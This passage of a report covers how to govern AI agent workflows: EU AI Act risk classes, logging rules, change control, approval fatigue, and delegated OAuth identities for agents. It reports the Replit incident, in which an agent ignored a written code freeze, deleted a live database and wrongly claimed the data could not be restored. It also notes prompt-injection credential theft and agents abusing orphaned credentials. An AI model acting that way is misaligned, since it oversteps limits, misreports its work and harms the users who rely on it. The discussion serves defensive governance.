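A system is high-risk under the AI Act because of either its link to a regulated product, such as a medical device, or its intended use. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Annex III lists specific purposes within eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. Those purposes do not include sorting invoices, answering questions about deliveries or copying contact details into a database.

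Under Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how sensitive its data is. The clinic's workflow handles medical histories, but it only copies four facts from an email to a database. The health-related uses in point 5 of the annex, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include pricing health insurance, triaging emergency patients and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare.

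The European Commission gives examples for these uses, several of which resemble workflows that a clinic or health authority might build:

| What the AI system does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Ranks patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Assesses applications for healthcare to decide whether an outside body should examine them further | High-risk, even if a person makes the decision to forward them |
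| Summarises medical reports for an official who decides on benefits | Exempt if the official reviews the relevant information in the reports |
| Tells staff who should assess an application for benefits | Outside this category |
| Transcribes emergency calls without ranking them | Outside this category |

Judging by these examples, the clinic's workflow is almost certainly not high-risk. That would be less certain if the practice manager also asked the model to mark urgent referrals. An ordinary referral clinic is not an emergency department, but a clinic that ranked patients on behalf of a public health service could influence who gets care and when. If the model suggested a diagnosis, the workflow might fall under the rules for medical devices. The manager could make any of these changes by adding a sentence to the prompt.

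A system that falls within a listed use but performs only a narrow procedural task can be exempt from the high-risk requirements, including Article 12. Its provider must still document the assessment that the system is exempt and register the system in an EU database.

The high-risk category may also be wider than vendors of general tools expect. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system marketed for almost any purpose as high-risk if its documents don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed them. An agent-building tool advertised for every office task could therefore be classified as high-risk, if it counts as an AI system at all.

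The draft guidelines also warn that a customer who repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published the draft for consultation.

### The same workflow with different data

The workflow in each row of this table has roughly the same steps as the clinic's, but the logging duty depends on the data and the organisation. The ordinary shop's workflow reads customers' emails and updates their addresses.

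| Workflow | Main rule | Duty to log | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient referrals at an American clinic | HIPAA Security Rule | Yes, activity in systems with patient data | None stated for logs; six years for required documentation |
| Patient referrals at a European clinic | GDPR | No express duty, but poor logging may breach Article 32 | None |
| Payments with full card numbers | PCI DSS | Yes, listed events and six details for each | Twelve months |
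| Loan applications at an American car dealer | Safeguards Rule | Yes, activity of authorised users | None stated |
| Customer addresses at a European shop | GDPR | No express duty | None |
| Customer addresses at an American shop | FTC Act | No express duty | None |
| A high-risk use in the EU | AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Six months |

The American shop comes closest to having no logging requirement, since no general federal law obliges it to log access to customers' addresses. But the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive security practices. In a case against the web hosting company GoDaddy, finalised in May 2025, the FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about its security and had failed to log and monitor security events adequately. A shop that kept poor logs but made no false promises would be harder to pursue, though it could not assume that it was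 free to keep no logs.

So a logging requirement does apply to the clinic if it is American, and to anyone whose workflow handles full card numbers. The claim that none applies is closer to the truth for a business with ordinary customer data, particularly in the United States.

### The case that existing rules are enough

People who think the existing rules are sufficient can point out that HIPAA and PCI DSS attach their duties to systems and data, so the rules don't need an amendment each time companies adopt a new kind of software. HHS took this view of AI in its January 2025 proposal. It wrote that HIPAA already protects patient data in AI training data and models, and it expected organisations to include AI tools in their risk analyses.

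Recent enforcement also suggests that many organizations fail by neglecting an existing duty. BayCare, a Florida hospital group, paid HHS $800,000 in May 2025 to settle a case that began when a stranger contacted a patient with photographs of her medical records. Someone had opened the records with the login of a former employee of a doctors' practice. HHS alleged, among other things, that BayCare had failed to review records of system activity regularly. HHS made a similar finding when it fined the eyewear company Warby Parker $1.5 million in February 2025.

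Neither case involved an AI agent, but agent workflows also carry the risk that an old login still opens patient records. HHS was able to act on that risk under existing law, and a rule that mentioned agents by name would not better protect a clinic that ignored its logs.

The same problem may arise under the AI Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects gaps at smaller companies that deploy high-risk systems, including in proof of monitoring and log retention. It also warns that teams cite an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight when they need a named reviewer and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

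Even a general legal rule can require logs to show who accessed a record. A Finnish nurse with HIV was treated at the hospital where she worked and suspected that colleagues had read her records. The hospital's system logged only the five most recent consultations of a record, and it identified the department rather than the person. In *I v Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights relied on a general right to privacy, which does not list log fields, to hold that Finland had failed to protect her private life. A database log that shows only a shared account has much the same defect as one that shows only a department.

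### The case that existing rules are too general

A company may keep the required logs and still be unable to explain what its agent did. The billing entry above contains all six details that PCI DSS requires, but it identifies only a service account. An American clinic could record every change to its patient database, review the log each week and still be unable to connect a wrong date of birth with the email and the model's answer. None of the rules clearly requires logs to show that connection.

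Logging the account name and the time may be enough for a fixed automation, but when a model chooses the step, those two fields leave out the information that explains an error.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* applies this objection to the AI Act. The paper argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes a minimum record of the interactions between people and AI.

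The paper doesn't entirely support the critics, though. It argues that ordinary system logs don't meet Article 12 as written, which would mean the law already requires more than companies record. But another lawyer could conclude from the same article that timestamps and tool calls are enough. Article 12 lists the purposes logs must serve but specifies which fields to record only for biometric identification, so for other systems there is no list to check either reading against.

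Businesses that must follow general rules complain about them too. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, objects that parts of the proposed Security Rule refer to "prevailing" standards without naming any. Its examples concern encryption and passwords, but an undefined logging standard would leave a small clinic with the same uncertainty. The group has an interest in rules that its members can build to, and a practice manager would need such rules too.

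The enforcement cases support the critics less than they support the other side. BayCare, Warby Parker, France Travail and GoDaddy show that regulators can act on poor logging or a failure to review logs under generally worded rules. But no regulator in those cases decided the main question, which is whether recording a service account's name is enough when an agent chose the action. *I v Finland* comes closer, but it concerned a state's duty to protect a patient from curious hospital staff, and the patient, a nurse, needed a court judgment to establish that duty.

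The compliance argument is therefore stronger than the critics' on whether agents need logs, but weaker on what those logs must contain. Regulators could make the required contents clearer without a new statute. HHS, for example, could publish guidance that "tracking user identity" means recording the workflow, the run and the person who authorised it whenever a program changes a patient's record. The clinic would then know that a database log showing thirty-one changes by one account was not enough.

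## Why approval procedures miss agent workflows

The clinic in the invented example already has approval procedures. Its IT contractor tests software updates before installing them, the owners read contracts with new suppliers, and every six months someone checks who has an account on the patient database. The practice manager still built the nightly workflow alone. Each check starts with a particular event, such as a software release or a purchase, and an agent workflow may never cause that event.

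### Changes without a software release

In software change control, someone other than the programmer reviews and tests a change before it reaches a live system. The procedure usually starts when a programmer submits new code.

Suppose the clinic also has a billing database, and last year the accountant shared its password with the practice manager through the agent builder's credential store. The manager opens the nightly workflow, adds a database step, picks the billing credential from a list and publishes the workflow. From the next run, it can read patients' unpaid bills. The manager wrote no code, and the contractor received no request to review the change.

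Rewriting a prompt takes even less effort. A prompt might tell the model to create a new record whenever it is unsure whether to update an existing one. The manager, tired of duplicates, changes this to "update the closest match". The steps and credentials stay the same, but a wrong match now damages an existing record.

The workflow can also change when nobody at the clinic edits it, because the model provider may update the model or withdraw it.

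A company can bring its workflows under change control by keeping their exported definitions in a code repository and requiring a second person to approve each new version. That would catch the new database step and the new prompt if makers cannot publish directly in the agent builder. It would miss a model update that the provider released under the same name.

### Change control under Sarbanes-Oxley

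The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives companies listed in the United States a legal reason to control changes to financial software. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year. Because a changed program can produce wrong accounts, auditors test controls over software changes, although the section does not mention them.

A listed hospital group might have a workflow that reads suppliers' invoices, uses a model to choose the accounting category and posts each invoice to the ledger. If the person who built the workflow adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat large repairs as equipment, the group will spread those costs over several years and this year's profit will rise. The ledger software is unchanged, so a change-control procedure triggered only by code releases would miss the edit.

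The group would struggle to justify leaving the prompt out of its controls, since the prompt decides how costs appear in the accounts. But the Act deals with errors large enough to matter to investors, so a workflow that sorts small purchases may need little attention. An accountant who reviews the large equipment entries each month might also catch the mistake.

Under the US auditing standard AS 2201, an auditor can sometimes rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the company manages program changes well and the control has not changed since the test. This works for a fixed calculation, but a model may classify two similar invoices differently even when nobody has edited anything, so last year's test is weaker evidence about this year's entries.

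### Access reviews, vendor reviews and consent screens

An access review starts on a set date, or when an employee joins, changes roles or leaves. The reviewer compares a list of accounts with the people or programs that need them. If the nightly workflow uses the practice manager's login, the reviewer sees only that the manager has access, which looks right. If it uses a service account, the reviewer sees that the account can add and update records, and those permissions don't change when the manager rewrites the prompt.

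Clinics usually review a vendor when they buy a product or renew a contract. The clinic may have reviewed its agent builder two years ago, when it used the product to send appointment reminders. The manager can now open an account with a model provider, pay by card and add the key to the builder without involving whoever signs contracts.

Vendors also add AI to products that customers have already approved. Help Net Security's *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* describes April 2026 updates that included Microsoft's agent nodes, which bring a model into fixed workflows. A company that had reviewed those workflows as ordinary automation would have no new supplier to prompt another review.

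A consent screen appears when an app requests access through OAuth. The practice manager might see that the agent builder is requesting permission to read the mailbox, but not that the workflow will send the text of the emails to a model provider. If someone adds that step later, the screen normally won't appear again. Using a database password or a model key doesn't trigger a consent screen at all. A company can require an administrator to approve OAuth grants, but for the clinic's workflow this would cover the mailbox and perhaps the staff channel, but not the patient database.

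### Approving the design and approving the run

If the clinic's owners had examined the nightly workflow before it went live, they could have approved its purpose, its four connections and its prompt, but they could not have known which date of birth the model would return for a referral that hadn't yet arrived. They could have tested it on fifty old referrals to estimate how often the model was right. But if none of the fifty mentioned two dates of birth, they would have learned little about how the model would handle the referral that caused the error.

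The clinic could ask a person to approve each entry. That person would receive a request only if the maker or the vendor had set a point where the software must stop. The night's entries would then have to wait until a receptionist arrived.

If an approval request shows only the patient's name and a date of birth, the receptionist has no reason to doubt the date. Including the sentence from which the model took the date might reveal a mistake.

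*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes asking for human approval when an action is risky or the system's confidence is low, and relaxing the checks as an agent proves reliable. Its example, an untested illustration, is an agent that writes emails and waits for approval before continuing. In the sample log, a language model judges when to ask for approval, and the software sends the request to the person who started the run. Both choices seem weak for regulated data, because the model could misjudge when to ask, and the clinic's practice manager would be approving the output of a workflow she built.

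### What happens when people get many requests

Approval requests lose their value if people accept them by habit. With about thirty new patients a night and one wrong entry in 500, the receptionist would see an error about once every seventeen nights. By then she would have approved hundreds of correct entries and would have good reason to expect each new entry to be correct.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding assistant, Claude Code, accepted 93% of the permission requests it showed them. The company published the figure while introducing a feature that replaces many of those requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the requests did little.

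A high acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped reading approval requests, because most of them may have been reasonable. To measure carelessness, a researcher would need to know how many harmful requests people accepted.

In another study of Claude Code, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work and stepped in. People who didn't trust the tool may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which would raise the share among experienced users even if nobody changed their habits.

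Programmers can often test and undo what a coding agent has done, but a receptionist checking medical records has fewer ways to notice a mistake. The Claude Code figures show that people readily give up step-by-step approval, but the clinic can't use them to estimate how many wrong dates its receptionist would miss.

Several agents together may also send approval requests faster than anyone can handle them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a concern. A clinic could reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only when an email contains more than one date of birth or when the model tries to overwrite an existing record. An ordinary software rule can detect both conditions, so the clinic would not have to rely on the model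 to flag uncertain cases.

### Agents that nobody has registered

None of these checks can begin if the people responsible don't know that a workflow exists. An unregistered agent runs in a company's systems but is missing from the company's inventory of known agents.

Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and AI agents, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for a report published in early 2026. About one in seven said that all of their organisation's agents had gone live with full approval from security or IT staff. The other organisations may still have approved most of their agents, so this figure can't be used to work out what share of agents went live without review. Respondents also decided for themselves what full approval meant, and Gravitee has a commercial interest in the result.

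Survey respondents can't report agents they don't know about. Nudge Security avoided this problem by taking its counts from its customers' systems, but those counts don't show how many of the agents the customers had already approved. Together, the two vendors' data are reasonable evidence that agents often go live without a full review, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many are unregistered.

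### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted the contents of a live database it had legitimate access to. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The database held details of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

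Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent in writing to make no more changes without permission. The agent still ran a command that emptied the database. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

Replit's software did not require confirmation before a destructive command ran on the live database. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions. The model could still produce a command that violated the freeze, and the software ran it because the agent's access allowed it. Approving the project at the start would not have helped, since Lemkin wanted the agent to work on the application and its database.

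Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's public posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. With separate databases, the same command during development would have destroyed only test data.

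Lemkin was trying out a new product and watching it closely, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents damage data in ordinary companies. It shows how fast the damage can occur even with the user present. A clinic that wrote "never delete a patient" in its prompt would be no better protected than Lemkin was. It could prevent such deletions by removing the delete permission from the workflow's database account.

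### Bank guidance on model risk

Under guidance from 2011, American banks validated statistical models, such as those that score loan applicants, before relying on them, and kept inventories of them. The current guidance leaves out an AI agent that reads loan applications, though it might seem to belong in the same procedure.

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank built a workflow like the clinic's, the guidance would not cover its fixed steps or its language model, but would still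 cover a conventional credit score that the workflow looked up.

However, the same footnote tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to decide which controls excluded systems such as agents need. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that these systems remain subject to the general expectations that apply to banks.

The exclusion also matters less because the guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC bulletin announcing the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

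Some of the guidance would suit an agent even though it does not apply to one. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, and a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis. The clinic's owners could have applied the second idea when referrals began arriving in a mailbox meant for parking questions.

The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however technically sophisticated the system is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

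Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. Examiners may still ask questions based on it, so banks have a practical reason to prepare answers.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank may therefore still have to explain its agents to an examiner even if the federal model-risk guidance doesn't cover them.

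### What FINRA recommends for agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) said that FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. The report listed risks of agents, including acting without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority, and multi-step reasoning that makes outcomes hard to trace. It suggested a formal review of generative AI by both business and technology experts, but on agents it mostly gave firms questions to consider, such as where to put a person in the process.

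Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA published the latest edition on 7 December 2026 and again warned about agents that complete tasks with little or no human validation. FINRA's suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes.

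These are suggested practices, but the last would rule out a workflow similar to the clinic's, in which a broker lets an agent read customers' emails and draft changes of address. If the broker followed the suggestion, an employee would have to enter each change.

A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The figure covers all generative AI, including tools that only summarise documents, and depends on what firms chose to report. It doesn't measure how many firms have agents in production or how many agents their compliance staff have missed.

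### Matching each failure with a remedy

The practice manager's workflow escaped review for several reasons, and a company that fixes only one of them will leave the others open.

| Failure | Remedy | What the clinic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the maker knows that the workflow exists | Inventory | List the workflow, its purpose, its data and its four connections |
| The maker changes jobs and nobody looks after the workflow | Named owner | Name one person who must answer for it and may switch it off |
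| Every workflow gets the same review, or none | Approval scaled to data and permissions | Require an owner of the clinic to approve any workflow that can change patient records |
| The workflow changes after approval | Renewed review after material changes | Review new connections, wider permissions, new kinds of data and changes to what the model may do |
| The maker can connect any system and publish alone | Platform rules on connectors and publishing | Block connections to patient systems by default and require a second person to publish |

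An inventory needs enough detail to support a decision. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's suggestions says a bank may document details including who or what can start an agent, what it can access, what it can do and when a person must review or suspend it. The clinic should not rely on makers to register their own workflows. It can compare the inventory with the workflows in the agent builder, the keys issued by the model provider and the accounts on the database. It should ask about any account that matches neither a person nor a listed workflow.

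In a small clinic, the named owner can be the person who built the workflow, but the owner should not be the only person who approves it. The owner also needs to be able to stop it at short notice. If only the IT contractor can disable the database account, a practice manager listed as the owner in the inventory can't cut off the workflow's database access while the contractor is away.

Matching the level of approval to a workflow's risk keeps the number of reviews manageable. A workflow that reorders printer paper could go live as soon as its maker registers it. One that answers questions about parking might need a colleague's agreement. The nightly referral workflow would need a review of its data, credentials and test results, and any workflow that could delete patient records should also need a person's approval for each deletion. The clinic would set the level according to how much harm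 the worst likely run could do with the permissions of the accounts the workflow uses.

Material changes are harder to define for an agent than for ordinary software. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt should not require a meeting, but adding the four words "update the closest match" could damage many records. The clinic could run a fixed set of invented referrals after every edit, including one with two dates of birth, and send the edit for review if any of the agent's actions changed. Help Net Security reports that Copilot Studio can now run such evaluations automatically and turn users' conversations into test cases. If those conversations contain patient data, the test cases would be another copy to protect.

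Tests will not detect that the mailbox has begun to receive a different kind of email. To catch this, the clinic needs to check incoming data or review the workflow on a fixed date, even if nobody has edited it.

Platform rules apply when the maker acts, so they don't depend on the maker remembering a procedure. Microsoft has introduced a central environment for its Workflows Agent, controlled by administrators, which makes it easier to consistently apply data loss prevention policies that restrict where data may go. Microsoft also offers a role that lets colleagues see how an agent performs without being able to edit or publish it.

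If the clinic allows the email connector and the model provider, a rule on connectors still can't distinguish an email containing a parking question from one containing a medical history. Platform rules also apply only on the platform where an administrator sets them, so the practice manager could build the same workflow in another product at home if she had the credentials.

### Does slow approval push makers to other tools?

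People who build these workflows object that strict approval procedures make the problem worse. A practice manager who has to wait six weeks for permission may use a personal account on another agent-building tool and enter the database password there. The clinic would then have the same workflow, but with a badly stored password and none of the records it usually keeps about workflows.

This is plausible, particularly when the alternative takes an afternoon to set up. The Gravitee and Postman surveys do not test it, because they did not compare similar companies with fast and slow approval. People may deploy agents without review because they are impatient with the approval procedure, but they could equally be unaware that it exists, as the practice manager in the example was.

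The objection justifies making approval quick for harmless workflows and giving makers an approved tool with a test database where they can work without asking, but it doesn't justify letting a workflow write to patient records without review. If such reviews take six weeks, the clinic should find out why. It may simply be that nobody is assigned to do them.

The clinic can also require approval before giving a workflow credentials. The practice manager can build a workflow in any product, but it cannot change the patient database without a credential that the database accepts. If the database administrator creates service accounts only for registered workflows with named owners, requesting an account starts the review. The administrator would also have to stop programs from logging in with employees' accounts, because otherwise the manager could give the workflow her own password and skip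 the review.

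## Giving agents their own identity and limited credentials

Giving the nightly workflow its own service account makes its changes identifiable in the database log. But anyone who copies the account's password can use it at any hour until someone changes it. A more complete solution is to give the agent its own identity and let it obtain, for each task, a token that works on only one system and expires within minutes.

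NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that agents should be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. Sharing a login between a person and an agent is a particular problem for payments and health data, where someone may later deny an action. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the cyber security agencies' guidance also recommends giving each agent a distinct identity.

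### From registration to revocation

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build this from existing standards. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose for now that the clinic's patient database accepts tokens.

The clinic first registers the agent. An administrator gives it exactly one identifier, such as "clinic/referral-intake", which does not change while that identity exists, so old log entries still make sense.

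The registration should also name the person responsible for the agent. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent that a team launches in a hurry on an existing service account. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details, and the finance system has approved the changes automatically. Nobody has named a sponsor for the agent or defined how much it can do on its own. If the agent had had a separate identity, the auditors could have traced the orders to it, but preventing the orders would have required narrower permissions.

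When the workflow runs, its software has to prove that it is the registered agent. It signs with a private cryptographic key, and other systems check the signature with the matching public key. Before issuing a credential for that key, a provisioning service can check the software and the environment it runs in, for example that the request comes from the clinic's own n8n server and that the server runs an approved version. The credential is short-lived, and the service repeats the checks at each renewal.

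Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must never have access to these credentials. Otherwise, an attacker could make the model reveal them by hiding an instruction in a referral email.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking those facts at every critical operation. If the clinic's signature also covered the prompt, changing the prompt to "update the closest match" would invalidate the identity until someone registered the new version. This would catch an edit that ordinary change control misses, but not an unannounced update by the model provider, because the clinic can't inspect a model that runs on someone else's computers.

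After proving its identity, the agent asks an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, for access to the patient database. The server checks the clinic's policy and returns a token that lets the agent add and update records there for ten minutes.

The database checks the token before making any change. It can verify the signature and expiry time itself, or check with the authorization server that the token is still active. Checking with the server takes longer, but it detects a revoked token immediately.

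To revoke the agent's access, an administrator disables its registration. The authorization server then refuses to issue new tokens, and existing ones soon expire. Systems can also subscribe to security warnings. Kasselman and colleagues require any system that receives a revocation notice to stop relying on saved tokens and decisions.

Short lifetimes help most against copied credentials. Many of the n8n tokens that GitGuardian found on GitHub still worked because they had no expiry date. A ten-minute token would have expired by the time it was found. An attacker who controls the clinic's server is harder to stop because they could keep requesting new tokens until someone noticed.

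Many tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it has a particular private key as well as the token. A thief who found a token protected this way in a log file could not use it without the key.

### A delegated token for the clinic's agent

Suppose the practice manager starts the workflow by hand at six in the evening to catch a late referral. She signs in and approves the agent's request, and the authorization server issues a delegated token. Its fields, which OAuth calls claims, might look like this:

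| Claim | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Practice manager | Identifies the person whose authority the agent uses |
| Actor ("act") | Referral agent | Identifies the program making the request |
| Scope ("scope") | Add and update patient records | Limits what the agent may do |
| Audience ("aud") | Patient database | Tells other systems to reject the token |
| Expiry ("exp") | 14 October, 18:10 | Ends the token's use |

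The authorization server signs the token, so nobody can change the scope or expiry time without invalidating it. The practice manager may be allowed to delete patient records, but this agent can't delete them for her because its token doesn't include that permission.

Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in a different claim, "client_id", and the user's in "sub". With either arrangement, the database can record both names.

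If the agent then writes the wrong date of birth, the two kinds of credential could produce these log entries:

| Log field | Shared password | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October, 18:02:09 | 14 October, 18:02:09 |
| Person | None | Practice manager |
| Agent | None | Referral agent |
| Account or token | "clinic_app" | Token number 4471 |
| Permission used | None | Add and update patient records |
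| Change | Patient's date of birth | Patient's date of birth |

With the shared password, the clinic still has to work out which of the workflows using it made the change. With the delegated token, the clinic can identify the workflow from the log, provided that the database copies the token's claims there. The token does not record why the model chose the daughter's date.

The log should contain the token's ID number or a hash of the token rather than the token itself, because anyone who finds a bearer token in the log can use it until it expires.

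### Token exchange when one agent calls another

Suppose the referral agent asks a second agent, a duplicate checker, to search for existing patients with the same name. If the referral agent forwarded its own database token, the duplicate checker could change records as well as search them. The database log would also attribute the duplicate checker's actions to the referral agent. Kasselman and colleagues warn against a similar practice, in which a tool forwards the token it received to the next service.

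OAuth token exchange, which the IETF published as a standard in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. In the clinic, it would work as follows:

1. The referral agent calls the duplicate checker with a token whose audience is the duplicate checker.
2. The duplicate checker sends this token to the authorization server, along with proof of its own identity.
3. The authorization server decides whether the duplicate checker may act for the practice manager, and for what purpose.
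4. It returns a new token whose audience is the patient database and whose scope is searching only.

The new token's subject is still the practice manager, but its actor is now the duplicate checker. Inside the "act" claim, a second "act" claim names the referral agent. The database bases its decision on the subject and the current actor, and the earlier actor is only informational. An investigator can then read the whole chain from one token, whereas a "client_id" claim has room for only one agent.

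Token exchange can also produce a token that doesn't name an actor, which makes the duplicate checker look exactly like the practice manager. The standard calls this impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that true delegation should replace impersonation because it keeps the agent distinguishable from the user. A product may support token exchange and still issue tokens that don't identify the agent, so the clinic would have to check an actual token to see whether it does.

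The authorization server also decides how much to narrow the scope at each exchange. South lists the lack of clear mechanisms for narrowing authority along a chain as an open problem. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, a speaker described agents that start other agents and share their own credentials with them, so every request seems to come from the original agent. According to the meeting notes, participants replied that tying credentials to a private key or using existing OAuth features might already prevent this sharing.

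South concludes that OAuth works well when an agent operates within one organisation while the user waits, but may be inadequate across organisations or in long unattended runs. If an outside company ran the duplicate checker, its authorization server would have to trust the clinic's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a further exchange for such cases, in which the agent would obtain a grant from the clinic's server and present it to the company's.

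### How a gateway uses a password for an agent

The clinic's real database accepts only a username and password. A gateway can stand between the database and the agent. The agent sends the gateway a request with its own short-lived token. The gateway checks the request and the token against the clinic's rules, logs in to the database with a password that only the gateway holds, carries out the request, and returns the result to the agent.

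A credential store gives less protection than a gateway, since GitGuardian showed that someone who builds workflows in n8n may be able to extract a stored key. With a gateway, that person could still send requests as the agent but couldn't take the credential and use it elsewhere. The gateway could also refuse a request to read the whole patient table.

The gateway can record the agent, the user and the request, but requests still reach the database under the gateway's account. Kasselman and colleagues explain that such intermediaries often end one secure connection and open another, so the identity proved on the first doesn't reach the target. An agent can sign each request to carry its identity past the intermediary, but an old database could not process the signature.

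A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If the old password remained in n8n's credential store, the receptionist's workflow could still log in to the database directly, and the gateway would not record it. When the clinic installed the gateway, it would have to change the password, store the new one only in the gateway, and set the database to accept this account only from the gateway's network address.

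NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any longer, and use them to gain more access. An agent that controls a screen may not need a separate credential, and South points out that such agents bypass the controls on APIs. If a receptionist were already signed in to the patient database, an agent operating her computer could change records through the database's ordinary screens, and the changes would appear under her name.

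The clinic can check for other routes by comparing the two logs each morning. Every change that the database log records under the gateway's account should match a request in the gateway's log. A change without a match means something else has the password. This comparison would miss the agent on the receptionist's computer, because it uses a different account.

### A scheduled run with no user present

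The practice manager is asleep at two in the morning and can't sign in to approve anything. If she had signed in earlier and left the agent a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, the token could name her as its subject. Her name would then appear beside changes she knew nothing about, and the workflow would still depend on her authority if she changed jobs.

The agent can instead act in its own name. OAuth supports this through the client credentials grant, in which the agent proves its own identity and no user takes part. The database log would then accurately record that the referral agent, and no person, was acting at that hour.

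This second arrangement suits the clinic better. Adding referred patients is the clinic's work and has to continue when the practice manager changes, so the authority should come from the clinic. The registration would name the practice manager as the agent's owner, responsible for its prompt and connections and for responding when it fails. Whoever approved the agent's access to patient records is responsible for that decision. The clinic remains legally responsible for the data under either arrangement, and naming the agent as the subject doesn't make the agent accountable.

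Delegation from a person makes more sense when the workflow uses that person's own data. If a workflow summarised one doctor's inbox overnight, its authority to read the messages would come from the doctor's permission. At the July IETF meeting, another speaker proposed a way for agents to access a user's data without refresh tokens when the user can't be contacted. Participants suggested several existing mechanisms and questioned whether the proposal belonged in that working group, but they did not agree on a solution.

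Because n8n's log events name no user for scheduled runs, a clinic using n8n would need its own list of owners.

Some requests may need fresh approval during the night. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the authorization server can refuse such a request or ask the user to approve it, for instance by a notification on her phone. A click in the agent's own window is not enough, because the authorization server has to issue a grant that other systems can verify. The existing standard for these notifications, according to the draft, fits poorly with approvals needed in the middle of a run. The clinic would find it simpler to refuse the unusual change and leave it for a receptionist in the morning.

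### What companies can use now

Companies can already use much of the underlying technology. OAuth tokens with limited scope and short lifetimes are common. Kasselman and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, as widely deployed. SPIFFE provides identifiers and automatic renewal of short-lived credentials.

In May 2025, Microsoft introduced a preview of Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts. An administrator can then find an agent and control its access separately from an employee's. This is useful where the target system accepts Entra's tokens. The clinic's database doesn't, so an agent with an Entra identity would still have to log in with the same username and password or go through a gateway.

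*Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Even large organisations have yet to combine such measures. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes Doug Cossa, an official, as acknowledging in August that the American government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing agents' identities.

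| Technology or project | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth tokens with scope, audience and expiry | In common use |
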